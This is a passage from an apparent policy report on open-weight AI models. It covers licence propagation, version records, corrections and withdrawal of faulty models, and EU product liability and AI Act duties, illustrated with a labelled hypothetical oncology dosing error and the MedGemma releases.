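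Restrictions can protect people further down the chain only if somebody passes them on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. They grouped behavioural-use licences with others written for AI models, such as Meta's. Where every licence in the chain was known, the application kept a licence of this kind in only 4.2% of cases, while a permissive licence was kept from dataset to application in 95.1%. Of 321 applications with known licences that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 did not have a licence in the same category as StarCoder's.

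An earlier study by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), put the share of applications that kept such a licence even lower, at 0.4%. The group also judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application conflicted with the model's licence. The higher share in the later study does not show an improvement, because that study covered only models that declare their training data, which most do not.

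Usage terms can also be lost when people adapt one model into another. *Gemma*'s original licence required anyone who shared an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. Yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, reports that when the licence label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT.

These studies compare licence labels, so they probably overstate how many developers broke a contract. An application's MIT label may apply only to its own code. Many applications contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face at run time, so the user may still have to accept the original terms there. But someone who reads only the application's licence usually won't learn that the model's makers forbade medical use.

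In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% did not include the licence text. That text contains both the user's permission and the releaser's disclaimer of warranty and liability. A university that labels its model but leaves out the licence file, which takes about a minute to add, may therefore find it harder to show that users accepted the model "as is".

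### Detecting and punishing a breach

A releaser has to learn of a breach before it can act. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting breaches are "severely lacking". Software can search public code for a model's name, but it may not reveal what people use the model for, and a hospital's internal system doesn't appear in public code. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would identify a model or its output. These could show that a summary came from the university's model, but not whether the company had tested it.

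Google reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". It cannot do so remotely for weights on a hospital's own servers.

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms. Developers had only suspended accounts and, in some cases, threatened to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers held back because a ruling that online terms are binding could hurt them more than it helped. Many AI companies trained their models on text from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A university has less to fear from such a ruling, but it also has less money for a lawsuit.

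A platform that hosts a model can restrict access to it without going to court. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face did this in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained an open model on posts from a far-right section of the forum 4chan. Kilcher's bot posted more than 30,000 messages there, and Kilcher uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. The platform had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that let visitors try it on the site, but staff then decided to block access completely.

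Hugging Face can remove a model because it controls its own site, whether or not anyone owns the weights. It could, for example, remove a copy of MedGemma uploaded without Google's terms. Removal does not affect copies that already exist elsewhere. It is also easier to justify for a model built to produce hate speech than for an oncology model that sometimes reports an outdated dose. A host cannot see that fault on the model's page, so somebody would have to report it.

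### Terms as norms and as notice

Chae and colleagues accept that breaches of usage terms are hard to detect and that lawsuits are often impractical, but argue that the terms can still set expectations in a community. They want sites that host models to make people acknowledge a model's known dangers before downloading it, give users a way to report misuse, and display well-documented models more prominently. They leave open whether these measures reduce misuse, which nobody has yet measured well.

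Henderson and Lemley concede that companies may follow terms a court would reject, to avoid an expensive dispute, and that people tend to feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. But the terms may then restrain the wrong people. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids getting around its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. Google has a similar ban for its health models. A careful researcher may give up a useful safety test, while someone who wants help with a poison ignores the policy. Henderson and Lemley also consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis arguably harmful, since a clinic that obeys one may lose a tool that would have helped its patients.

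The defence is stronger for honest mistakes than for deliberate misuse. Hospitals and the companies that sell to them have lawyers who read contracts and want to comply. If a company accepts a clear warning and then ignores it, a patient's lawyers can use that to show the company was careless, even if the releaser could not have enforced the clause. Google's clause on outputs would help the patient's lawyers less, because it does not mention any particular fault.

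The university could have turned the warning suggested earlier, that nobody had tested the model on patient records, into a licence condition. Every applicant would have had to click to agree not to use the model in patient care before testing it on records like their own. It could also have required tests with changed doses, but only if it had already thought of the problem, in which case the university should have run the test itself.

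## Version records, corrections and withdrawal

Within a month of the hospital's report, the university in the dosing case posted a corrected model. The correction helps future patients only if the company installs it, and it doesn't reveal what went wrong. An investigator who reruns the wrong copy may get the right dose and conclude that the doctor misread the summary. Without knowing which copy produced the summary, nobody can tell whose change caused the fault or which other summaries need checking.

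### How Hugging Face tracks versions

A model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, which is a folder containing its weights, settings, vocabulary files and model card. Each time the releaser changes something, the site stores a commit, a dated record of the change with a 40-character identifier. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) explains that releasers can also attach a tag such as "v1.0" to mark a stable version. A tag is easier to read, but the releaser can move it to a different commit, so the identifier is safer to record.

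Many developers ignore both. The sample code on Google's page for *medgemma-4b-it*, the small version of MedGemma 1, loads the model by name alone, which fetches whatever the repository contains that day. Version pinning, which means naming the exact commit and recording it so that the same files load every time, takes only a few extra words of code.

A commit identifier is of little use if the releaser deletes the repository. Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022) announced that releasers could give a model a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give to papers. The DOI's record includes the model's address, version and creation date, according to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*. The DOI also protects the model from deletion. In the forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*, a user who had created one by accident was told that only Hugging Face's staff could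 remove such a repository.

A model's page can also link to its base model. For example, Google's page for the small MedGemma 1 links to a version of Gemma 3. The link gives the base model's name but not the commit, so it doesn't show whether the releaser used a copy from before or after a correction.

### What releasers record

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found a version number in the names of only 6.6% of 52,227 language models. A sample of 384 names contained 148 naming patterns, which combined details such as the base model, size and training method in different orders.

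The repositories' histories contained about 524,000 changes to weight files, 41% of all file changes. Ajibode and colleagues treat each one as a possible new version not reflected in the model's name. This probably exaggerates the problem, though even one unannounced change can mislead an investigator. Some changes must be first uploads or automatic saves during training. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found a median of 27 minutes between commits, and few teams finish a new model that quickly.

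Where models have version numbers, these are less informative than those of ordinary software. Many programmers use semantic versioning, with three numbers such as 2.1.3. They change the first number when programs built on the old version may stop working, the second when they add features, and the third when they fix a bug. Ajibode and colleagues found that whole-number model versions such as v2 had more changes on average (31) than versions such as v1.1 (10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. A hospital therefore can't tell from the number whether it needs to repeat its tests.

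Tags are rarer still. Castaño and colleagues found them on only about 550 of some 380,000 models in November 2023, or one in 700. Most models in the same collection had also been revised little, since 71% had fewer than five commits. A model left unchanged since its upload hardly needs a version number, but any faults it had have also gone uncorrected.

Documentation also gets shorter when people adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a model card for 67% of 1.86 million models, and for nearly all of those with a declared parent or descendant. An adapted model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models had cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. A short card can be good, but if the university had warned on its card about old doses, someone using an adapted version might never have seen the warning.

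### MedGemma 1 and 1.5

Google keeps better records than most developers. It released MedGemma 1 on 20 May 2025 and corrected the 4-billion-parameter version on 9 July. That version's vocabulary had lacked the token that marks the end of an image, which made the model slightly worse at tasks combining images and text. The *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the fault, states that text-only tasks were unaffected, and gives the corrected model the version number 1.0.1.

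However, a developer who downloaded medgemma-4b-it in June and another who did so in August have different models with the same name. The creation date doesn't help tell them apart, because Google's own site gives 20 May for the small model and the card on Hugging Face gives 9 July. A commit identifier would show which version each developer has. It would also cover the vocabulary files, which a record of the weights alone might miss.

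The next version got a new name and its own repository. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, announced it in January 2026 and compared it with the old small model:

| Test | MedGemma 1 | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about patient records | 68% | 90% |
| Extracting data from laboratory reports | 60% | 78% |
| Classifying findings in MRI scans | 51% | 65% |
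| MedQA exam questions | 64% | 69% |

The result for patient records matters most for a tool like the company's. On those questions, the small MedGemma 1 had scored slightly lower than the general Gemma 3 model of the same size (67.6% against 70.9%). A company that chose it in 2025 to summarise hospital records would have had a model no better at reading them than the general one, and could have known this from the model card, where Google had published both scores. The test used artificial records, and real ones may give different results.

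MedGemma 1 remained available, and Google's *MedGemma* lists it beside version 1.5, which replaced only the small model. In July 2026, the old small model's page showed 284,977 downloads in the previous month. Google's *MedGemma release*, a page that groups the models together, showed about 146,000 for version 1.5, though perhaps for a different month. Some of these downloads are probably automatic, and some users have good reason to keep a version they have tested.

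Other developers may not know about the newer version. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* refers readers to the card for MedGemma 1, but the release notes on the old model's page stop at the July 2025 repair. A developer who finds the old page first won't learn from those notes that version 1.5 makes about a third as many errors on patient records. Google could fix this by adding a sentence about version 1.5 to the notes.

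### Why two copies with the same name can answer differently

Many people run compressed copies of a model, in which software has rounded the weights to save memory. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If these are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. Each change is small, but billions of them together can alter the output.

Suppose a model is choosing the docetaxel dose to write and gives "60" a score of 2.14 and "75" a score of 2.10. If the tool always takes the highest score, it writes 60. In a compressed copy of the model, "60" might score 2.11 and "75" might score 2.12, so the tool would write 75.

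Even identical files can give different answers if the tool picks words partly at random. If "60" and "75" are the only candidates, the chance that the uncompressed model writes 60 is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.04/T))

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this is 51%, so the model would give the wrong dose in almost half of its runs. At 0.1 it is 60%. Michaelov and colleagues add that hardware and software versions can change a model's behaviour too.

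A name may also refer to copies from different sources. Ollama hosts a compressed copy of MedGemma 1.5 as *medgemma1.5*, and its label at least indicates the 8-bit compression. On Hugging Face, the user zero0303 has uploaded a copy with the same model name as Google's and a copy of Google's model card. There is no sign that this copy behaves differently, but a log that recorded only "medgemma-1.5-4b-it" would not show whether a hospital had used Google's copy or zero0303's. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to note when and where they downloaded a model and, if they can, to keep a copy.

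### Tracing one summary

For the dosing case, a complete record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | The university's oncology model, commit 7c1e… | University |
| Base model and commit | The open 8-billion-parameter model, commit 02ab… | University |
| Later fine-tuning | None | Company |
| Compression | 4 bits per weight | Company |
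| Prompt template | Template 12, with its full wording | Company |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, random seed 481 | Company |
| Retrieved documents | 14 passages from the patient's record, with dates | Company's search program |
| Date and software | 14 June 2027, with program versions and hardware | Company and hospital |

The random seed is a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices. With this record, an investigator can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

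1. Rerun the recorded setup to see whether it writes 75 again.
2. Look for the note about the lower dose among the retrieved passages. If it is missing, the company's search program failed to find it.
3. If the note is there, run the model without compression. If it now writes 60, the company's compression probably caused the error.
4. If it still writes 75, give the same text to the base model. If that writes 60, the university's training probably introduced the fault. If it writes 75 as well, the fault probably came with the base model.

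One run per step isn't enough, because the output varies by chance. If a setup writes the old dose in 30% of runs, a single run with a new seed will miss the fault 70% of the time. Twenty such runs have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.7^20) of showing it at least once.

Such records take little storage. At 50 kilobytes each, records for 100,000 summaries a year would take up 5 gigabytes, less than a third of the space that an 8-billion-parameter model needs at two bytes per parameter. The retrieved passages contain private medical information, so the hospital should store them itself. It already keeps the medical records they come from, so it has less reason to delete the passages than Nabla had to erase its recordings.

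The company has to build this logging into its tool, because no doctor could collect the entries by hand. The university has to state on the model card which commit of the base model it started from, which is a smaller task but one that nobody else can do.

### Ways to correct a published model

The easiest way to correct a model is to overwrite the old files without telling anyone, but a university that did this could fairly be accused of hiding its mistake. Software that loads the model by name and checks for updates gets the repair, even if its owners never read notices. But those owners are then using a model they haven't tested, and people with saved copies don't hear about the fault. An investigator who downloads the model afterwards may find nothing wrong. The old files usually remain in the commit history, but only someone who suspects a change will look there.

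A new numbered version with a change log avoids most of this. The log should state what was wrong, how the university tested the repair and whether anything else changed. Investigators can then compare the two versions. However, many people may keep using the old version, as the downloads of MedGemma 1 suggest.

A public warning can help people who keep the old version. Retraining and testing took the university up to a month, but it could have put a one-sentence warning on the model card the day it confirmed the fault. With a specific warning, such as "Versions before 1.1 may report an old dose after a dose change", a hospital knows what to look for.

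It also helps the hospital find the summaries it needs to check, if the hospital has kept version records. Suppose the tool wrote 100,000 summaries in a year, 25,000 of them with the faulty version. Checking the doses in those 25,000 at three minutes each would take 1,250 hours. Without version records, the hospital would have to check all 100,000, which would take 5,000 hours. In either case, the hospital could start with patients whose records contain more than one dose of the same drug.

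Withdrawing the weights stops new downloads from that page, but it can break tools that fetch the model at startup. It can also destroy evidence if the university deletes its only public copy. A partial withdrawal would be better for the oncology model. The university could close public downloads of the faulty version, leave the page up with an explanation, and give the old files to investigators and researchers who ask. Meta, by contrast, closed Galactica's demo but left its weights available to anyone.

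### Copies and derived models

None of these measures changes copies that people have already downloaded or models they have made from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 declared descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were compressed copies. If IBM corrected the original, the makers of the compressed copies could compress the new version, but the makers of the fine-tuned models would have to repeat their training and tests. Anyone who had built on one of these 18 models would have to wait for its maker to update it. Golden and Mahvar mention hundreds of community variants of MedGemma, and there may be more that nobody has declared.

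The university can still follow the links on Hugging Face to find models declared as descendants of its own and write to their makers. It can publish the artificial records that exposed the fault, so that others can test their own versions, and the training examples that repaired it. It can also ask other hosts to label or remove old copies. Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a potentially influential "chokepoint" because so many organisations distribute their models there, but it controls only what is on its own site.

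Journals face a similar problem when they retract a paper. They can't delete copies that readers have downloaded, so they usually keep the paper online with a clear notice that it is unreliable. A faulty model's page should have such a notice too. But a retracted paper does no new harm unless someone reads or cites it, while a faulty model in a hospital tool can produce new errors every day.

In that respect a model is more like a medical device. When a manufacturer recalls a device, it contacts the hospitals that bought it and can often repair the device on site. The university can't do this alone if people downloaded its weights without leaving contact details. The company can, because it knows which hospitals bought its tool. Once it learns of the fault, it should warn them all and either replace the model or switch off the affected function, whether or not the law requires it to supply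 updates. If it does nothing, it is mainly responsible for later injuries, even though the university made the original mistake.

### Stability against prompt correction

Researchers may need old versions of a model to check earlier results. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that social scientists should choose models with replication in mind, and advise them to start with small, open ones. If the university deleted the version of the oncology model that had a fault with doses, nobody could properly check the results of a team that had used it to sort 10,000 abstracts.

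Hospitals also need stability, because a new version can be worse at something the old one did well. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which performance changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A fix for dose errors could likewise make a model worse at reporting allergies.

Patients can also be injured while the company tests a new version. In an invented example, the old fault injures one patient every ten days and testing takes ten days, so waiting for the tests leads to one expected injury. If the company installs the new version untested, there is a 5% chance of a new fault that injures one patient a day and goes unnoticed for 30 days, which gives 0.05 × 30, or 1.5 expected injuries. With slightly different figures, installing it at once would be safer.

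The company can avoid much of this dilemma by removing doses from the summaries while it tests the repair, and telling doctors to read the doses in the record. This takes doctors some time but protects patients immediately.

The university could make the corrected model the default download and keep the faulty one available under its own commit and DOI, with the warning attached. This would give both researchers and hospitals most of what they need. But if a model's fault is that it helps people design a dangerous virus, the releaser should remove public access to the old version and let only vetted investigators use it, even if some published results then become harder to check.

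## Liability under European law

If everyone in the dosing case were in the European Union, the patient's best claim would probably be against the company that sold the tool. The patient would have to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the company was careless. The university would probably owe nothing under the same rules, as long as it gave its weights away freely and not as part of a business.

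The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains these rules and replaces a product liability directive from 1985. Its articles are binding, and its recitals explain what the lawmakers meant. It covers products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier than in the original text. The university publishes its model in January 2027, so the new rules would apply. They may not apply to MedGemma 2, which Google announced on 3 December. If its weights were available in Europe before the 9th, the old directive probably governs them, and it was never certain that the old directive covered software.

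### Products and damage

The new directive makes software a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, but it excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software".

Weights are hard to classify as either software or information. They resemble information because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it, but they then largely determine what the tool writes. A court could treat them as software or as a component of the company's tool, since Article 4 allows a component to be intangible. No court has decided this yet.

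The company could also argue that the summary was only information. The patient could reply, with good reason, that the company's program went wrong while it was running and dropped the reduced dose, unlike an e-book reader, which works properly even if the author wrote nonsense. Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits this failure well. This question is also undecided.

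Only people can claim, not companies or universities, and Article 6 limits them to three kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The patient's kidney damage clearly qualifies. The claim would cover medical costs and lost income, plus pain and suffering where national law compensates for it, and member states may not cap the total. Scientists would often get less. For example, if a chemistry model left a cooling step out of a synthesis and the flask exploded, a student could claim for burns, but the laboratory could not claim for its ruined spectrometer.

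### Defects and warnings

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. Patients can surely expect a tool that summarises cancer records to report the current dose of a chemotherapy drug.

Under recital 31, the company couldn't make an otherwise defective product safe just by warning doctors to check the record. The recital also counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A doctor in a busy clinic who reads only the summary is a similar case. Warnings still affect what people are entitled to expect, so a model offered only for teaching may not have to be as safe as a tool sold to hospitals.

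Under Article 7, the university's corrected model would not by itself prove that the first version was defective. Releasers therefore have less reason to fear that publishing a correction will count against them in court.

### Proving the defect

Article 10 requires the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which would include its version records. The court must presume that the tool was defective in any of three situations:

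- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The tool breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The tool obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

Recital 46 gives an example of broken safety rules that matters for AI, a product without the logging that the law requires.

Some patients will have trouble proving their case even with the evidence, because the technology is so complex. If the difficulty is excessive, the court will presume a defect or a causal link once they show that it is likely. Under Recital 48, which refers to machine learning, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

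The patient in the dosing case may not need much of this help, because anyone who compares the summary with the hospital record can see the error. A patient who received a model's mistaken advice to wait would find it harder to show that the advice came from a defect rather than from a reasonable medical judgement.

### Faults that nobody knew about

Article 11 exempts a maker from liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the best accessible knowledge, not what the maker knew. The company could have discovered the old doses by testing a few hundred records with changed doses, so this defence would probably fail.

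The rule is stricter than a negligence standard. A defect too rare to show up in a modest test was still discoverable with a larger one, so a commercial maker would probably be liable even if it had not been careless. This strictness is deliberate, since Recital 2 presents liability without fault as a way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

### Control through updates

A maker can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. This defence does not cover defects in software that the maker still controls, including a lack of updates needed for safety. Under Article 4 and recital 19, a maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates.

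The company clearly keeps control if it can send its hospitals a new version. Someone who releases weights can post a new version but can't make anyone install it. The phrase "ability to supply" updates, read literally, covers anyone who can upload a file, but few people would call that control over a copy on somebody else's server. Courts will have to decide whether to read the phrase literally.

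The choice will matter most when medical advice changes after a model's release. The tendency to keep old doses was in the university's weights from the start, so control is irrelevant to that fault. But suppose a commercial releaser publishes a sound model in 2027, and health authorities lower the recommended dose of a drug in 2028. The model keeps recommending the old dose and injures someone in 2029. If the releaser still has control, it may be liable for failing to supply an update. If not, it can argue that the model was safe when it was released.

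### Modifying someone else's model

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control, and then supplies it as part of a business, counts as a manufacturer under Article 8. Other product safety law may define what is substantial. Where it does not, Article 4 sets two conditions:

1. The change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee.
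2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Turning a general chat model into an oncology model could well meet both. Compressing a model to run on a phone is a harder case, because the original maker may have expected it and the loss of accuracy may be small.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. For example, someone who replaces a car's brakes can use this defence if the airbag is faulty. Fine-tuning, however, often changes nearly every weight in a model, so hardly any part is left untouched. The modifier could instead show that the base model makes the same mistake, but no court has decided whether that would be enough.

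### When a free release is exempt

To avoid hampering research and innovation, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, uploading software to an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. Software supplied by a non-profit organisation is usually treated as non-commercial.

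Charging nothing isn't enough, because the definition of supply in Article 4 includes commercial supply "free of charge". A free release can count as commercial in several ways:

- The releaser asks for personal data and uses them for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.
- The product is part of a sponsoring campaign.
- The maker produces it for a service that public funds pay for.

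The condition about personal data could apply to a university that collects names and addresses through an access form to warn people about faults. A warning about wrong doses arguably concerns safety rather than security, though a court would have little reason to punish the university for it. If the university passed the addresses to its fundraising office, the release would be much harder to call non-commercial.

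Google charges nothing for MedGemma, but a court could still see the release as part of Google's business, since a free model can bring developers to a company's paid services.

### Whether restricted weights count as open source

Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. Weights under Apache 2.0 come close to this description. EvolutionaryScale's licence for the small ESM3 does not, because it forbids commercial use. OpenRAIL-M is in between, since it lets anyone use the model except for the purposes it prohibits.

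Even weights under Apache 2.0 may not qualify, because without the training data and code, nobody can rebuild a model from its weights the way a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code. But people can still run, change and share the weights without the data or code, and those are the freedoms described in recital 14. No court has decided the question.

For a university, the answer matters less than it seems to. Even if its terms are too restrictive for the exemption, a product is on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A maker that proves it never put the product on the market is not liable under Article 11. The four combinations would probably work out like this:

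| Terms | Release is part of a business | Release is not part of a business |
|---|---|---|
| Free and open source | Liable for defects | Exempt |
| Restrictive | Liable for defects | Not liable if the releaser proves that it never put the model on the market |

A non-profit that releases a model under restrictive licence terms therefore mainly loses the favourable assumptions that recital 14 makes about open-source software. Whether the release was commercial usually matters more than the licence.

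Injured people can still have a claim despite the exemption. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, even though the people who wrote it are not. The company cannot defend itself by blaming the university's weights. This rule is close to the view that the deployer should be responsible, and it gives the company a strong reason to test any free model before using it.

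### The dosing case under the directive

| Party | Probable position | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Liable as manufacturer, even if the fault came with the weights | Whether the wrong summary is a product defect or mere information |
| University | Exempt if the release was open and non-commercial | Whether weights are software, and whether they can be open source without the training data |
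| Base-model developer | Possibly liable if it supplied the model commercially and the fault was already there | Whether the university's fine-tuning frees it from liability |
| Hugging Face | Not liable merely for hosting a non-commercial model | Whether it is a distributor of commercial models |
| Hospital | Not liable under the directive as a buyer, but perhaps under national law | Whether it becomes a manufacturer if it builds its own tool from free weights |
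| Doctor | Not liable under the directive, but perhaps for malpractice under national law | How much checking national courts will expect of doctors |

If Hugging Face is a distributor, it could be liable for a defective commercial model when nobody can identify a liable business in the EU. It could avoid liability by naming such a business, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

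A hospital that downloads weights and builds its own tool takes on more risk than one that buys a tool. Article 4 counts anyone who makes a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer. A public hospital can't easily argue that it isn't a business, because recital 26 treats products made for publicly funded services as having a business character. The hospital would then be liable for defects in its tool, even if it built the tool carefully and never sold it.

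The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient. Under Article 13, the injured person's own negligence can reduce the maker's liability, but a third party's contribution to the injury does not. The company may still recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

If several manufacturers are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them under Article 12. Suppose the patient loses €600,000 and the company can pay only €200,000. If the university is exempt, the patient has to seek the other €400,000 from the hospital or the doctor under national law, where fault may be harder to prove. If a large business had released the same defective weights commercially, the patient could collect the €400,000 from it. Patients therefore lose the most money from the open-source exemption when a small company builds on a free model.

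Article 15 forbids makers to limit or exclude their liability towards an injured person, so contracts can't change what the patient may claim, but they can settle who ultimately pays. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree not to recover damages from that firm, and Article 12 expressly upholds this. Google's indemnity instead protects the larger party. Article 15 does not forbid that, because it protects only the injured person.

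### Biased advice without an injury

The tool discussed earlier recommends a scan for 30% of rich patients and 20% of equally ill poor ones. A poor patient who misses a scan but stays healthy has no claim under the directive. Recital 24 lists discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic loss as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. The patient might have a claim under national discrimination law or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

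If the patient had a tumour that the scan would have found, there is an injury, but it is hard to prove that the bias caused it. Out of 100 poor patients, 80 get no scan. At the rate for rich patients, 70 would have got none, so 10 of the 80 missed a scan because of the bias. For any one of the 80, the chance that bias was the reason is 10/80, or 12.5%, which is too low to call it the likely cause.

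The patient could seek stronger evidence by having an expert rerun the tool on the same record with only the income changed, much as Omar and colleagues did with their emergency cases. If the tool then recommends the scan every time, the link is much stronger. The expert can do this only if the hospital or the company kept a record of the tool's version and the prompt.

A recent change to EU law makes it easier to find such biases before anyone sues. It lets developers and deployers process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). With safeguards for the data, a hospital could compare a model's recommendations across ethnic groups.

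### An invented reference in a paper

An astronomer who publishes an invented reference and loses a grant has suffered only economic loss, so the directive gives them no claim against the model's maker. A researcher credited with a work that never existed also has no claim, unless the false credit causes a medically recognised psychological injury. In both cases, the rules of journals and employers will matter more than product liability.

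An invented reference could also contribute to a physical injury, for example if a doctor gives a dose that a review article recommends based on a trial a model made up. The article is information, not a product, so the patient would have to base the claim on the software that generated the reference and show that its defect led to the injury through the actions of the authors, reviewers and doctor. Under Article 13, their mistakes do not reduce the maker's liability, but the patient still has to prove the causal link.

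### The AI Act and the size of a model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and lets regulators fine them, but it does not compensate patients. Some of these duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding and do not apply to liability law, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

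A model is presumably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer can estimate the number of operations with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the base model in the dosing case has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

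6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

The base model is well above the threshold. Training a model of the same size from scratch, in one pass through a collection as large as Galactica's 106 billion tokens, would take only about 5.1 × 10^21 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that only transcribe speech or predict the weather. Evo 2 would probably not be general-purpose either, because it generates DNA rather than language. An astronomy chat model like AstroSage is harder to exclude, since it can usually still write code and answer questions about other subjects.

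### The one-third rule

Most scientific groups modify someone else's model, and the Commission counts them as providers of a new one only if the modification is significant. As a guide, it asks whether the further training took more than a third of the operations that went into the original. If the university trained the base model on another 50 billion tokens, it used

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21

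operations. That is 0.33% of the original training, about a hundredth of what the rule requires. The university would have needed 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. If it could neither find out nor estimate the figure for the base model, it would use a third of 10^23 instead, which is still about 14 times its own total.

The university therefore has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Even if it had passed the threshold, it would have had to document only its own changes and training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

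Training compute is a poor measure of medical danger. Training a model on fifty billion tokens of cancer papers can change what it writes about doses while leaving its general abilities almost unchanged. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and chose it partly because developers can estimate it easily. As a result, the AI Act's model rules do not require anyone to document the training that specializes a model.

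The one-third rule applies only to those who modify another provider's model. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle and never counts as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By this reasoning, Google's duties for Gemma would extend to the MedGemma models it builds from Gemma, however little extra training they take.

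### The AI Act's open-source and research exemptions

The AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from these duties, except for the most powerful models. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

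The exemption disadvantages integrators, whom the documentation is meant to help. But it applies only if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information about the model's use, including its capabilities and limits. A base-model developer that knew its model had a fault with changed doses and left this out of the published information could have trouble meeting this condition.

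The European Commission also sets conditions for the licence. A model does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, bans sharing it, or sets extra conditions for services with many users. The provider may not charge for the model, nor may it collect personal data in return unless it uses the data only for the model's security. It may verify its users' identities if it does not discriminate unfairly.

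The guidelines are less clear about forbidden uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use besides terms about attribution and sharing. Another permits specific, proportionate and objective safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on designing pathogens would probably qualify. Google's ban on content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people" is probably too broad. A licence that satisfies the guidelines could still fail to meet the product liability directive's own description of open source.

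Research has separate exemptions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide in Hugging Face's community section, describes full or partial exemptions for models developed for research. Publishing the weights may end the exemption for prototypes, since the Commission lists uploading to a public repository as an example of putting a model on the market. A university could reply that the Act, like the directive, requires a commercial activity. None of these arguments would help the company, because it sells its tool to hospitals.

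The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, though for open weights a recall could stop only new downloads.

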